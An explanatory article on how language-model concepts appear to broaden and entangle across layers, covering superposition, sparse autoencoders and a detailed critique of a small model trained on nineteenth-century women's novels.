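# How concept associations broaden and entangle across depth in language models

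## What it means for a concept to broaden or entangle inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It computes the prediction through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and several dozen or more in a large one, and researchers can record the numbers each layer produces. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. A common picture in this research is that units near the input tend to respond to something plain, such as a single word, while units in later layers respond to something closer to a topic or an idea.

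Some people infer from this picture the stronger claim that concepts also become more entangled with one another as depth increases, so that in late layers the parts of the model that handle one concept partly handle another. This claim matters most to people who audit models by examining their internals. If an auditor finds that a model's units for religion overlap with its units for violence, she may have found a prejudice. She may also have found only that late layers mix most concepts together, in which case the units for religion and gardening would overlap about as much.

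### Layers, neurons, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers (several thousand in a large model). Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total for a token is its residual stream, and depth is a measurement's position in the sequence of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an output head converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

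The numbers at any of these points, for a given input, are the activations, and a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations. In the MLP, each coordinate goes through its own nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual coordinates. The residual stream has no such step. If we rotate it and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, the model computes the same thing, but every coordinate now means something else. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that the MLP has a privileged basis, and they usually keep the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis. Counting concepts per coordinate therefore measures something different in the MLP than in the residual stream.

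The residual stream does seem to have meaningful directions. The best-known example comes from word vectors, which predate today's models. Among them, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and its strength on a given input is how far the activations extend along that direction. This is probably true of many concepts but not all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites work that found days and months arranged in circles, each of which takes two dimensions.

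A probe is the usual way to find the direction for a concept that someone has already named. To find a direction for marriage, researchers record one layer's activations on texts about marriage and on other texts, then train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights are the direction. Repeating this at every layer shows how the classifier's score changes with depth. A good score shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. They also describe how Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found single neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the model's prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

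### Broad, polysemantic, entangled

Suppose a unit in some middle layer responds to "bride", "dowry", "registry office", "silver anniversary" and, more weakly, "divorce lawyer". This unit is broad because it responds to many different terms, all related to marriage. An earlier unit that responds only to the word "wedding" is narrow. If the model builds the broad unit out of narrow ones in earlier layers, the concept has broadened. This is not a fault in the model, and is arguably the purpose of having layers.

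Suppose a unit responds to weddings, Portuguese football results and semicolons in computer code. The unit is polysemantic, and someone who sees it switch on learns only that one of these three unrelated things is probably present. Neurons in real models are often this hard to interpret, or harder. The online research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that short explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4 accounted for more than half the variance of only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons (under 2%) in GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model.

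Entanglement is a relation between two concepts. Suppose the directions for marriage and religion in some layer lie 60 degrees apart. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point opposite ways. Here it is 0.5. A text about a registry-office wedding, with marriage at strength 1 and no religion, will still give a reading of 0.5 along the religion direction. Concepts can also be entangled by sharing units. If four of the ten units that respond to marriage also respond to religion, switching off the religion units also damages the model's representation of marriage.

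These conditions are easy to mistake for one another. A unit for family law that responds to marriage, adoption and inheritance is broad but coherent. But a researcher who lists marriage, adoption and inheritance as three separate concepts will record the unit as polysemantic, and will also record that marriage and adoption share a unit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by treating a human concept as a set of examples and a unit as the set of inputs that activate it. Polysemanticity is then a mismatch between the unit's set and the sets that people have named. In the paper's illustration, one unit covers both tigers and cars, while three different units cover tigers. On this account, how polysemantic a unit is depends on the chosen list of concepts, so counts from studies with different lists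 are not comparable.

Auditors may still be able to identify a single concept by combining units that each respond to several. For example, an input that activates the tiger-and-car unit could be about tigers or cars, but requiring all three tiger units to be active at once can exclude the cars.

### Superposition, and what interference does to a reading

A space can have no more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. A layer a few thousand numbers wide therefore has room for only a few thousand features that don't interfere with one another, and a model that writes competent English about law, cooking and football presumably needs many more. Elhage and colleagues developed the idea that networks store the extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

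Write wᵢ for the direction of feature i, with length 1, and fᵢ for its strength on some input. The layer's activation vector is then the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its strength. To read feature i, project the activation vector onto wᵢ. The result is

reading of i = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summing over every other feature j

The first term is the strength of feature i, which is the quantity we want to read out. The sum is interference, to which each other feature contributes its strength times its overlap with feature i.

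The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle. Each pair overlaps by the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. Shi and colleagues work out what happens when one feature is active and when all three are equally active, and the formula gives the results for other cases.

| Strengths of the three features | Raw readings | After turning negatives to zero |
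| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, setting negative readings to zero, as a ReLU does, recovers all three features without error, even though they share two dimensions. When two are active, this clipping still removes the false reading on the absent feature, but the two present features are each read at half strength, and clipping can't correct that. If one of the two is much weaker than the other, its reading is clipped to zero as well, as the third row shows. When all three are equally active, the vector is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no method of reading the vector can distinguish the two cases.

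Interference affects interventions as well as readings. Ablation means removing the contribution of a unit or direction to see what depends on it. If only feature 2 in the triangle is active, at strength 1, ablating the direction of feature 1 lowers the reading of feature 2 to 0.75, even though feature 1 is inactive. An experimenter who didn't know the geometry might conclude that the model computes feature 2 partly from feature 1.

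The triangle works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three features appears independently on 1% of inputs, about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has two or more. The clipped readings are perfect on the other ninety-nine. If each feature appears on 30% of inputs, that share rises to about a third, and the errors are too frequent for the triangle to be worthwhile.

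Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring features in a pentagon have a positive overlap, which the ReLU doesn't remove, so the network also learned a slight negative offset. This removes small false outputs but slightly reduces the true ones.

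A linear probe can miss much of a stored feature because it has no clipping step. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one dimension and point opposite ways, each present independently with probability p. A readout that clips negative values to zero is wrong only when both features are present, and it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of a feature's variance, or 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains 50% at every p. So when a linear probe does poorly at some layer, the concept may still be there in a form that the next layer's nonlinearity can recover.

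### Mixed neurons without superposition, and the reverse

Superposition is a hypothesis about how a layer stores its features. It is one of several that would explain polysemanticity, an observation about what neurons respond to. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

A neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. If marriage has the direction (1, 0) and chess has (0, 1), each concept has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron carry some of both concepts, but the directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back recovers the concepts without loss. Shi and colleagues exclude this case by defining superposition to require that the feature directions themselves overlap and that a single decoder can read every feature back to a stated accuracy. Random initial weights can also push two features towards the same neuron, and training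 can leave them there even when the network has more neurons than it needs. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y, by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y and subtracting one from the other. Its neurons therefore respond to both inputs, even though the network has enough neurons to represent them separately.

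Superposition without polysemantic neurons can happen only where there are no neurons in the strict sense, as in the residual stream or word embeddings. In a layer with real neurons, two directions that overlap must both be nonzero on at least one neuron, so superposition there always makes some neurons polysemantic. This distinction matters because much of the evidence about depth comes from the residual stream.

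Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the sharpest recent bounds on how many features a layer can hold. They consider a layer that must store n features, of which at most k are active on any one input, and require a linear probe for each feature to recover its strength to within a fixed error. They prove that a width of order k² log n is enough, and that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k). For a fixed k, the number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially with the width of the layer. The upper bound comes from choosing directions whose pairwise overlaps are all below the permitted error divided by k. The interference from k active features then adds up to no more than the permitted error, even if it all has the same sign.

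The required width depends most strongly on k, the number of features active at once. Doubling k takes roughly four times the width, whereas a decoder that could solve an optimisation problem for every input would need only about twice the width. These results leave out constant factors and describe the best possible layer, so they give no figures for any layer of an actual model.

Garg and colleagues also separate the direction that stores a feature from the direction that reads it. For accurate reading, the probe for one feature must be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the others, but the storage directions may overlap a good deal among themselves. In the marriage and religion example, with marriage stored along (1, 0) and religion along (0.5, 0.87), a religion probe along (0, 1.15) reads exactly 0 on a pure marriage text and 1 on a pure religion text. The false religion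 reading of 0.5 came from using religion's storage direction as the probe. This fix fails once features outnumber dimensions, since no probe can then be perpendicular to the storage directions of all the other features. Still, a large cosine between two stored concepts doesn't by itself show that the model confuses them.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of open language models and concluded that all of them show strong superposition. Squared overlaps between vectors shrank in inverse proportion to width, as expected when many vectors are packed into a small space. The paper measured the output head, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Shi and colleagues note that this leaves out the intermediate layers, which are most of what a study of depth needs to cover.

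### Sparse autoencoders and their known faults

If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, reading its neurons one at a time is the wrong way in. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that someone trains afterwards on recorded activations from one layer. It rebuilds each activation vector out of a few active units chosen from a very large set. Zhang and colleagues write it as follows, with x for the activation vector, a for the activations of the SAE's own units and x̂ for the reconstruction:

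z = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = ReLU(z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

Each unit is an SAE feature, which reads from one direction, a row of the encoder matrix W_enc, and writes to another, a column of the decoder matrix W_dec. The b terms are constant offsets. The loss penalizes both reconstruction error and total activity, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. Top-K, a common variant, drops the activity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input. JumpReLU, another variant, learns a separate threshold for each unit. None of these losses includes a term for concepts that a person would recognise. Researchers hope that sparse reconstruction will find such concepts anyway, and it often does, but the ways in which it fails directly affect measurements of mixing.

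Feature splitting is the mildest of them. A small SAE might have one unit for marriage, while a larger one trained on the same layer may instead have separate units for wedding ceremonies, divorce law and spouses in obituaries. The model hasn't changed, but the measured number of units per concept is higher and each unit is narrower. The effect can be extreme. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which an SAE used 593 units for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, while a variant that also had to preserve the model's output used two.

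In feature absorption, a general unit fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific unit represents them instead. Suppose an SAE has a unit for religion and a unit for mosques. Both should be active on a text about a mosque, but training penalizes total activity, and a single unit whose writing direction contains both "mosque" and "religion" incurs a smaller penalty than two units. If the two directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, two units add 2 to the penalty, while a single combined unit adds about 1.41 and gives the same reconstruction. The religion unit therefore stays active on churches but not on mosques. An auditor who tracks that unit will see no religion in texts about mosques, an error introduced by the SAE. The standard test for absorption uses the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. Shi and colleagues report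 that on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, an SAE design that trains nested dictionaries cut measured absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and reduced explained variance by two percentage points. It is less clear whether the improvement carries over to concepts like religion.

Both faults vary with the width of the SAE, which the researcher picks in advance. Absorption tends to get worse as width grows. Width also doesn't show how many features the model has. One SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million units, but roughly 12 million of them ever switch on. If too few units are allowed to be active per input, the SAE merges features that tend to occur together, so two concepts that the model may keep apart end up sharing a unit. A comparison across depth should therefore hold width and the number of active units per input fixed. Even then the comparison may not be fair, because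 an SAE of the same width will capture a smaller fraction of the features in a layer that has more of them.

A readable label does not prove that a unit is real. Shi and colleagues report a control in which an SAE with its dictionary frozen at random values scored 0.87 on a standard automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

### The hypothesis as something to measure

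The claim that concepts broaden and entangle with depth is too vague to test, but it can be made precise in two ways. Both require a fixed list of concepts, a type of unit, and a rule for when a unit counts as responding to a concept. The first prediction is that the average number of concepts per unit rises from early layers to late ones. The second is that pairs of concepts share more of their units with depth, measured as the fraction of units responding to either concept that respond to both. For concepts represented as directions, the analogous prediction is that their overlaps grow.

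The average number of concepts per unit doesn't determine how much any two concepts overlap. Suppose there are four concepts, A to D, and four units, with every unit responding to two concepts and every concept using two units. If A and B use the same two units while C and D use the other two, A is completely entangled with B and shares no units with C. If the concepts form a ring instead, each one shares a single unit with each of its two neighbours. An audit of how a model associates religion with violence therefore needs to measure the overlap between those two concepts and compare it with the overlap between comparable pairs, because a general rise in concepts per unit doesn't show whether that pair has become more entangled.

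How entangled a layer looks also depends on the rule for deciding when a unit responds to a concept. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, many neurons have one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Their strongest activations seem to reflect one feature and their weaker ones several, so a layer looks less entangled under a strict threshold than under a lenient one. A study might instead measure how far a unit's precision on its best concept exceeds its precision on the others, and check whether that gap narrows with depth. Any such measure can also be wrong when two concepts share only a word form, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money.

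The idea that mixing should rise with depth had some support before anyone measured it carefully in language models. Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2022 that the fraction of polysemantic neurons increases in later layers of InceptionV1, an image-classification network. They suggested that this happens because later layers detect higher-level features, which are rarer (a floppy ear appears less often than an edge) and therefore sparser, and sparser features produced more superposition in their toy networks. In language models, however, their experience was that neurons in the very first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. They attribute this to sparsity too, because if the first layer's job is to tell apart the "die" of English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, each of its features is very rare. They give no figures for either remark. On their explanation, polysemanticity depends on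 how rare a layer's features are, and a language model, unlike the image network, may already have very rare features in its first layer.

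## A small model trained on novels: later features respond to more concepts

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on novels written by women, mostly in the nineteenth century. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on every layer and recorded which social and moral concepts each SAE feature responded to. Features in later layers distinguished less sharply between their best and second-best concepts than features in layer 2 did. They write in the abstract that the analysis showed "how associations expand and entangle with depth". The paper is a preprint marked as a draft subject to revision.

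Their main aim is to study a body of text through a model trained on it, and their findings about depth are a side result. They therefore chose a corpus whose themes literary scholars already know well. If the model connects marriage with money, a reader of Jane Austen can judge whether the novels do too. Auditors of commercial models usually can't make that check because they can't see the training data.

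### The model, the autoencoders and the prompts

The corpus contains 37 novels (7.6 million tokens) by ten authors active between 1778 and 1880, including Frances Burney, Austen, the three Brontë sisters and George Eliot. The model card, *GPT & Prejudice*, describes a standard GPT-style network with eight layers, a residual stream 896 numbers wide and about 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. That is roughly sixteen parameters per training token, so the model could probably memorize much of the text.

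Mahran and Simbeck trained a separate SAE on each layer's output vectors. The SAEs have 2,688 to 4,480 units, three to five times the width of the residual stream. These units are SAE features in the sense used here, though Mahran and Simbeck call them neurons.

To find out what the features respond to, the researchers assembled 665 short prompts covering eleven concepts: male, female, family, marriage, love, emotion, duty, society, class, wealth and scandal. They ran the prompts through the model and the SAEs, then scored every feature on how well its activation picked out the prompts for each concept.

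### Average precision and the gap

The score is average precision (AP), which is based on a ranking of all the prompts by how strongly they activate the feature. For each prompt that belongs to the concept, precision is the fraction of prompts from the top of the ranking down to and including that one that belong to the concept. AP is the mean of these fractions. It is 1 if every prompt for the concept ranks above every other prompt.

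Suppose there are only ten prompts, and one feature ranks them like this:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | marriage | wealth | marriage | marriage | duty | wealth | love | duty | wealth | love |

The marriage prompts are at ranks 1, 3 and 4, where the precision is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so their AP is 0.81. The wealth prompts are at ranks 2, 6 and 9, where the precision is 1/2, 2/6 and 3/9, so their AP is 0.39. Marriage is the feature's primary concept because it has the highest AP, and wealth is its secondary concept. The gap between them is 0.42. A second-place concept that is too weak doesn't count, so some features have only a primary concept.

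The gap is the study's key measure of mixing. It is large when a feature detects one concept much better than any other on the list, and small when the feature detects its second concept nearly as well as its first. Mahran and Simbeck also report polarity, a related score for how far the primary concept outweighs the secondary one. Polarity is 1 for a feature with no secondary concept.

A small gap is evidence of mixing only if both AP values are also reasonably high. A feature with AP 0.60 for marriage and 0.55 for wealth has a gap of 0.05 and detects both concepts. A feature with AP 0.15 and 0.10 has the same gap but barely detects either.

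### The figures by layer

Mean primary AP is 0.223 in layer 1, peaks at 0.265 in layer 2, and is about 0.23 after that. The mean gap falls from 0.135 in layer 2 to 0.068 in layer 8, and mean polarity falls from 0.41 in layer 2 to between 0.22 and 0.23 in layers 7 and 8. The number of selective features (those that pass the study's test for responding to a concept) grows from a handful in the first layer to its highest in the deepest layers. Mahran and Simbeck conclude that early layers hold a few relatively pure detectors and late layers hold many entangled ones.

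The gap halves, but only about half of that change comes from features responding more to their second concept. Subtracting the gap from the mean AP gives a mean secondary AP of about 0.130 in layer 2 and 0.162 in layer 8, assuming both averages cover the same features. Late features are therefore somewhat better at detecting a second concept (secondary AP rises by about 0.03) and somewhat worse at detecting the first (primary AP falls by about 0.035). Only the rise in secondary AP should count as responding to more concepts.

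Layer 1 is a bigger problem for the trend. Its mean polarity is only 0.127, the lowest of the figures given above and well below those of layers 7 and 8. By this measure, purity jumps in layer 2 and then declines, so the early layers are the purest only if layer 1 is left out. Layer 1's average probably means little because the layer has so few selective features. But layer 2 also has relatively few, so its high average deserves some suspicion too.

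The averages also hide what happens to the best detectors. The paper's list of strongest features includes one male detector from every layer between 2 and 7:

| Layer | Feature | Primary concept | AP | Secondary concept | Polarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1466 | male | 0.56 | none | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2130 | male | 0.59 | love | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2130 | male | 0.61 | family | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2246 | male | 0.64 | family | 0.67 |
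| 6 | 4328 | male | 0.74 | none | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1773 | male | 0.67 | family | 0.63 |
| 7 | 121 | family | 0.56 | female | 0.47 |

The number 2130 appears twice, but each layer has its own SAE, so the two aren't necessarily the same feature. The best male detector improves with depth until layer 6, where it is also completely pure by the study's measure. The average falls in late layers, but the model can still have a clean feature for a concept there. An auditor looking for the model's representation of "male" would do better in layer 6 than in layer 2.

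### Which concepts share features

Concepts differ a lot in how pure their features are. These are figures for features that have the given concept as primary:

| Primary concept | Features | Mean AP | Mean polarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| female | 121 | 0.304 | 0.265 |
| marriage | 80 | 0.274 | 0.283 |
| society | 77 | 0.309 | 0.293 |
| family | 77 | 0.274 | 0.138 |
| wealth | 22 | 0.216 | 0.112 |

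Wealth is rarely a primary concept but is the fourth most common secondary one. Scandal is the primary concept of a single feature.

For each layer, Mahran and Simbeck draw a graph that links two concepts if some features have one as primary and the other as secondary. Layer 1 has only a few links, centred on female, with family and marriage close by. Layer 4 has 16 different pairs. Most still involve gender, family and marriage, but emotion now pairs with both male and female, and the first links to wealth, society and scandal appear. In layer 8 the graph is dense. Marriage links strongly to society and wealth, and duty links to emotion and marriage. Love and marriage are only weakly linked, and class and scandal stay at the edge.

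The researchers also find these links in the novels. They cite a character in *Pride and Prejudice* who defends accepting a proposal for financial security, and they argue that the period treated love as an unreliable basis for a match. They also note that the concept male has the purest detectors, while female is linked to nearly every major concept. They tentatively attribute this to the novels taking a woman's point of view and describing men as objects.

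### Related concepts or unrelated ones

The links just described seem to join related concepts. The paper calls late features "increasingly polysemantic", which suggests instead that unrelated concepts share a unit. Marriage and wealth go together in these novels, as do family and female, since most talk of sisters, mothers and daughters is about both. A feature for "a sister's prospects", like a unit for family law, would be coherent and still show a small gap.

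All eleven concepts are related social or moral themes from the same sort of novel. A late feature that responds to marriage, bad weather and semicolons would score as responding only to marriage, because no prompt set tests for weather or semicolons. The study therefore mostly measures overlap among related themes and provides very little evidence about polysemanticity as defined earlier. Adding a dozen concepts such as sea voyages, illness, food and horses, which presumably all appear somewhere in the 37 novels, would have provided a baseline of unrelated pairs.

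The weak link between love and marriage is some evidence that late features don't combine concepts at random, since random mixing should often put two themes this prominent in the same feature. But love is also the primary concept of relatively few features, and a concept with few features will have few links however the model combines concepts. To account for this, one would need to compare each link with the number expected from how many features the two concepts have. The graphs instead scale the thickness of each link by layer, which only makes the layers easier to compare.

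It would also help to check whether concepts that share features tend to occur in the same sentences of the novels. The researchers have the complete training text, so they could label its sentences for the eleven concepts, but they report no such control. If co-occurrence predicted the links equally well at every layer, depth would add nothing beyond the statistics of the books. The case for entanglement with depth would be much stronger if late layers linked concepts that rarely appear together in the text.

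The prompts can also create links between concepts. A prompt about marriage will often mention a husband or a wife, so a feature that responds only to gender will activate on it, and will be assigned marriage as a secondary concept if the runner-up score is high enough. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that their results depend on the prompts and on subjective annotation, and that society, class and scandal were hard to capture in a short prompt. They see the dependence on prompts as a strength because users can adapt the prompts to their own domain. That flexibility is useful for exploring a corpus, but the dependence makes it harder to tell whether the model itself mixes the concepts.

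### More features, more links

Late layers have a larger number of selective features, and this alone makes a graph of concept pairs denser. Eleven concepts form 55 possible pairs. If each two-concept feature picked a pair at random, five features would produce about five different pairs, twenty would produce about 17, and a hundred would produce about 46. The graph would fill in even though no feature responded to more concepts. Drawing the same number of features from every layer and recounting the pairs would control for this, but the study reports no such comparison.

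The average gap has a similar weakness. Concepts differ in typical polarity, and late layers include features for concepts, such as duty and emotion, that hardly appear in early layers. If all the selective features in a layer were marriage features with the average polarity for marriage, the layer would score 0.28. Replacing half of them with average family features would lower the score to 0.21, even though the average polarity for each concept stayed the same. This probably doesn't fully explain the fall from 0.41. Computing the trend separately for each concept would show how much of the fall remains.

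It is unclear why the count rises. The study applies a fixed activation threshold of 5.0, and in many language models the vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this growth as exponential in several models, and *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports 4.3-fold growth across the analysed layers of GPT-2 small and 1.5-fold growth in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Longer vectors generally produce larger SAE activations unless they are rescaled first, so more features would clear a fixed threshold in late layers even if they were no more selective.

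An earlier version of the study gives a reason to doubt that this happened here, though. It used a twelve-layer model trained only on Austen, with SAEs on layers 6 and 12. The SAE on layer 12 had a lower squared error than the one on layer 6 (0.101 against 0.425) but matched the direction of the original vectors less well (a cosine of 0.804 against 0.923). Both can be true only if the vectors at layer 12 were much shorter, about a third as long by a rough calculation. If the eight-layer model behaved the same way, a fixed threshold would have made late features harder to count, and the reported growth in selective features would understate the real growth. Reporting vector lengths for each layer of the eight-layer model would settle the question.

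### Chance

An AP of 0.23 has to be compared with the AP a feature would get by chance. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on film editing, shows in a short simulation that randomly ranking many items gives an AP close to the share of items that belong to the concept. If the 665 prompts were divided evenly among eleven concepts, each concept would have about 60 prompts and chance would be about 0.10, so a mean AP of 0.23 would be well above chance. But if prompts carry several labels and a quarter of them count as female, chance for female is about 0.25, and a feature that scores 0.23 on it does no better than chance.

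The share of positives also affects the comparison between a feature's two concepts. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how precision depends on the ratio of positive to negative cases at fixed true and false positive rates. Suppose a feature activates on half the prompts for a concept and on 5% of all others. If the concept has 60 prompts, precision is 0.50. If it has 120, precision is 0.69. So a feature that responds equally well to two concepts will have higher precision for the one with more prompts. Since the prompts are the same at every layer, this can't create a trend with depth unless the mix of concepts that features respond to changes from layer to layer.

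Selection also raises the primary score, because the primary concept is the best of eleven and the researchers then average over the features that did well out of several thousand. In simulations of random predictions, *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that the area under the precision-recall curve, a close relative of AP, exceeded its baseline by up to about 0.10 at some class ratios. Random scores would also produce a gap above zero, because the largest of eleven scores exceeds the second largest.

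Mahran and Simbeck don't report the usual control, which is to shuffle the concept labels among the prompts, rerun the whole procedure at each layer and compare the results. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) includes a comparison with chance for a vision model. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which scores a feature by how similar its several text descriptions are to one another, repeated the scoring with random descriptions for each group of layers. The real scores were clearly higher for most models, but for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct they were often close to the random ones at every depth. In Mahran and Simbeck's results, strong features like the male detector in layer 6, with an AP of 0.74, are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the many weak features that drive the averages might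 be.

### What the autoencoder adds

Some of the mixing may come from the SAEs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs that have fewer units than the model has features. In their simplest test, the SAE has one unit and there are two perpendicular features, the second of which appears only when the first does. The unit learned a blend, with a component of the second feature about a quarter as large as that of the first, although ideally it would represent only the first. This happens because the training loss is lower when the SAE reconstructs both features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly.

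If most passages about wealth in the novels are also about marriage, and the SAE has no separate unit for wealth, the marriage unit will absorb part of the wealth direction. The feature will then respond to both concepts even if the model keeps them perfectly separate. Chanin and colleagues found this blending in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, and it was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below. The small model's SAE widths range from 2,688 to 4,480, and almost all of that range is below 4,096, though the layer 6 SAE must be wider because the table above includes its feature 4328. The comparison isn't exact, since a small model trained on novels presumably has fewer features to represent than Gemma does.

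This kind of blending explains links between related concepts better than it explains a trend across layers, since Chanin and colleagues saw no large effect of layer. For the SAEs to create the trend, they would have to get worse with depth, which could happen for two reasons. First, the SAEs in the study don't have the same width at every layer, so the comparison across depth doesn't hold the SAE fixed. Second, the merging caused by allowing too few active units could be worse in late layers. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested a toy model with an average of 2.0 active features, using an SAE that allowed only 1.8 active units. The units mixed features in proportion to how correlated the features were, and didn't mix them when the correlation was zero. If late layers have more features active per token, an SAE with the same limit on active units would blend more there.

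Mahran and Simbeck report the width and reconstruction quality of each SAE, but they infer the trend from raw averages without correcting for either. Quality may vary a lot between layers, since cosine similarity in their Austen-only model fell from 0.923 at the middle layer to 0.804 at the last. Still, ablating the units most related to a concept in that model lowered accuracy by 10.7% at layer 12 and by 0.87% at layer 6, so the late units weren't meaningless. They may matter more partly because no later layer can compensate for the damage.

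### From eight layers to eighty

The researchers know every sentence this small model learned from, training takes less than two hours, and anyone can retrain it on altered text. Someone could remove half the passages where marriage and money appear together and see whether the shared features disappear. That would test whether those passages cause the shared features, which no audit of a commercial model can do.

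The model is a poor guide to large ones in other ways. Layer 8 is both a deep layer and the last one, so a change there could reflect depth in general or preparation for predicting the next token. Studying a model with eighty layers could distinguish these explanations. The model's quality is also uncertain. Its Austen-only predecessor had a perplexity of 90.55, so its uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among about ninety equally likely options. A model that has learned only surface patterns in its text may not represent the abstract concepts whose behaviour in late layers is being studied. The same two researchers have also used SAEs to study religion and violence in larger models.

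The narrow corpus may matter more than the model's small size. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, common features got their own dimensions and rare ones had to share. Gender, marriage and family are among the most common concepts in these novels, so training should favor representing them cleanly. A model trained on the web must also represent chemistry, tax law and football, and marriage is absent from most of its inputs. Marriage is then under much more pressure to share directions with other concepts, which needn't be related to it. The mixing in the model trained on novels could therefore understate what happens in a large model, or it could be a different phenomenon that arises because the novelists really did write about these themes together.

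## Following a feature from one layer to the next

Mahran and Simbeck trained a separate SAE on each layer, so their layer-by-layer averages don't show whether any feature of one layer still exists in the next. To learn whether a concept broadens with depth, researchers first have to find which feature in layer 4, if any, continues a given feature in layer 3.

Some features will have no match even if the model does nothing between the two layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that SAEs differing only in their random starting weights learn partly different features, with more overlap in smaller models and smaller SAEs. A count of unmatched features across two layers therefore probably overstates how much the model changed, and the natural baseline would be the mismatch between two SAEs trained on the same layer.

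### Matching by activity

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched features by when they are active. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, and through an existing set of SAEs with 24,576 features per layer. They then compared every pair of features in adjacent layers, about six billion pairs. Three of their four measures count a feature as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum. For an upstream feature u and a feature d one layer later:

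sufficiency = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where u is active)

necessity = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where d is active)

Jaccard similarity = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

The fourth measure, Pearson correlation, uses the activation strengths and is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. Some invented counts show what the first three measures can detect:

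| What happened to the concept | u active | d active | Both active | Sufficiency | Necessity | Jaccard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Narrowed | 1,000 | 200 | 190 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Broadened | 200 | 1,000 | 190 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Jaccard similarity is the same for narrowing and broadening, but sufficiency and necessity distinguish them.

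Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passed through if it has a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with some feature in the next layer. They chose 0.95 by judging whether the machine-written labels of random pairs near a trial threshold meant the same thing, then adjusting the threshold. By this standard, more than half of the features appear and disappear at each layer, and the fraction rises to 80% in later layers.

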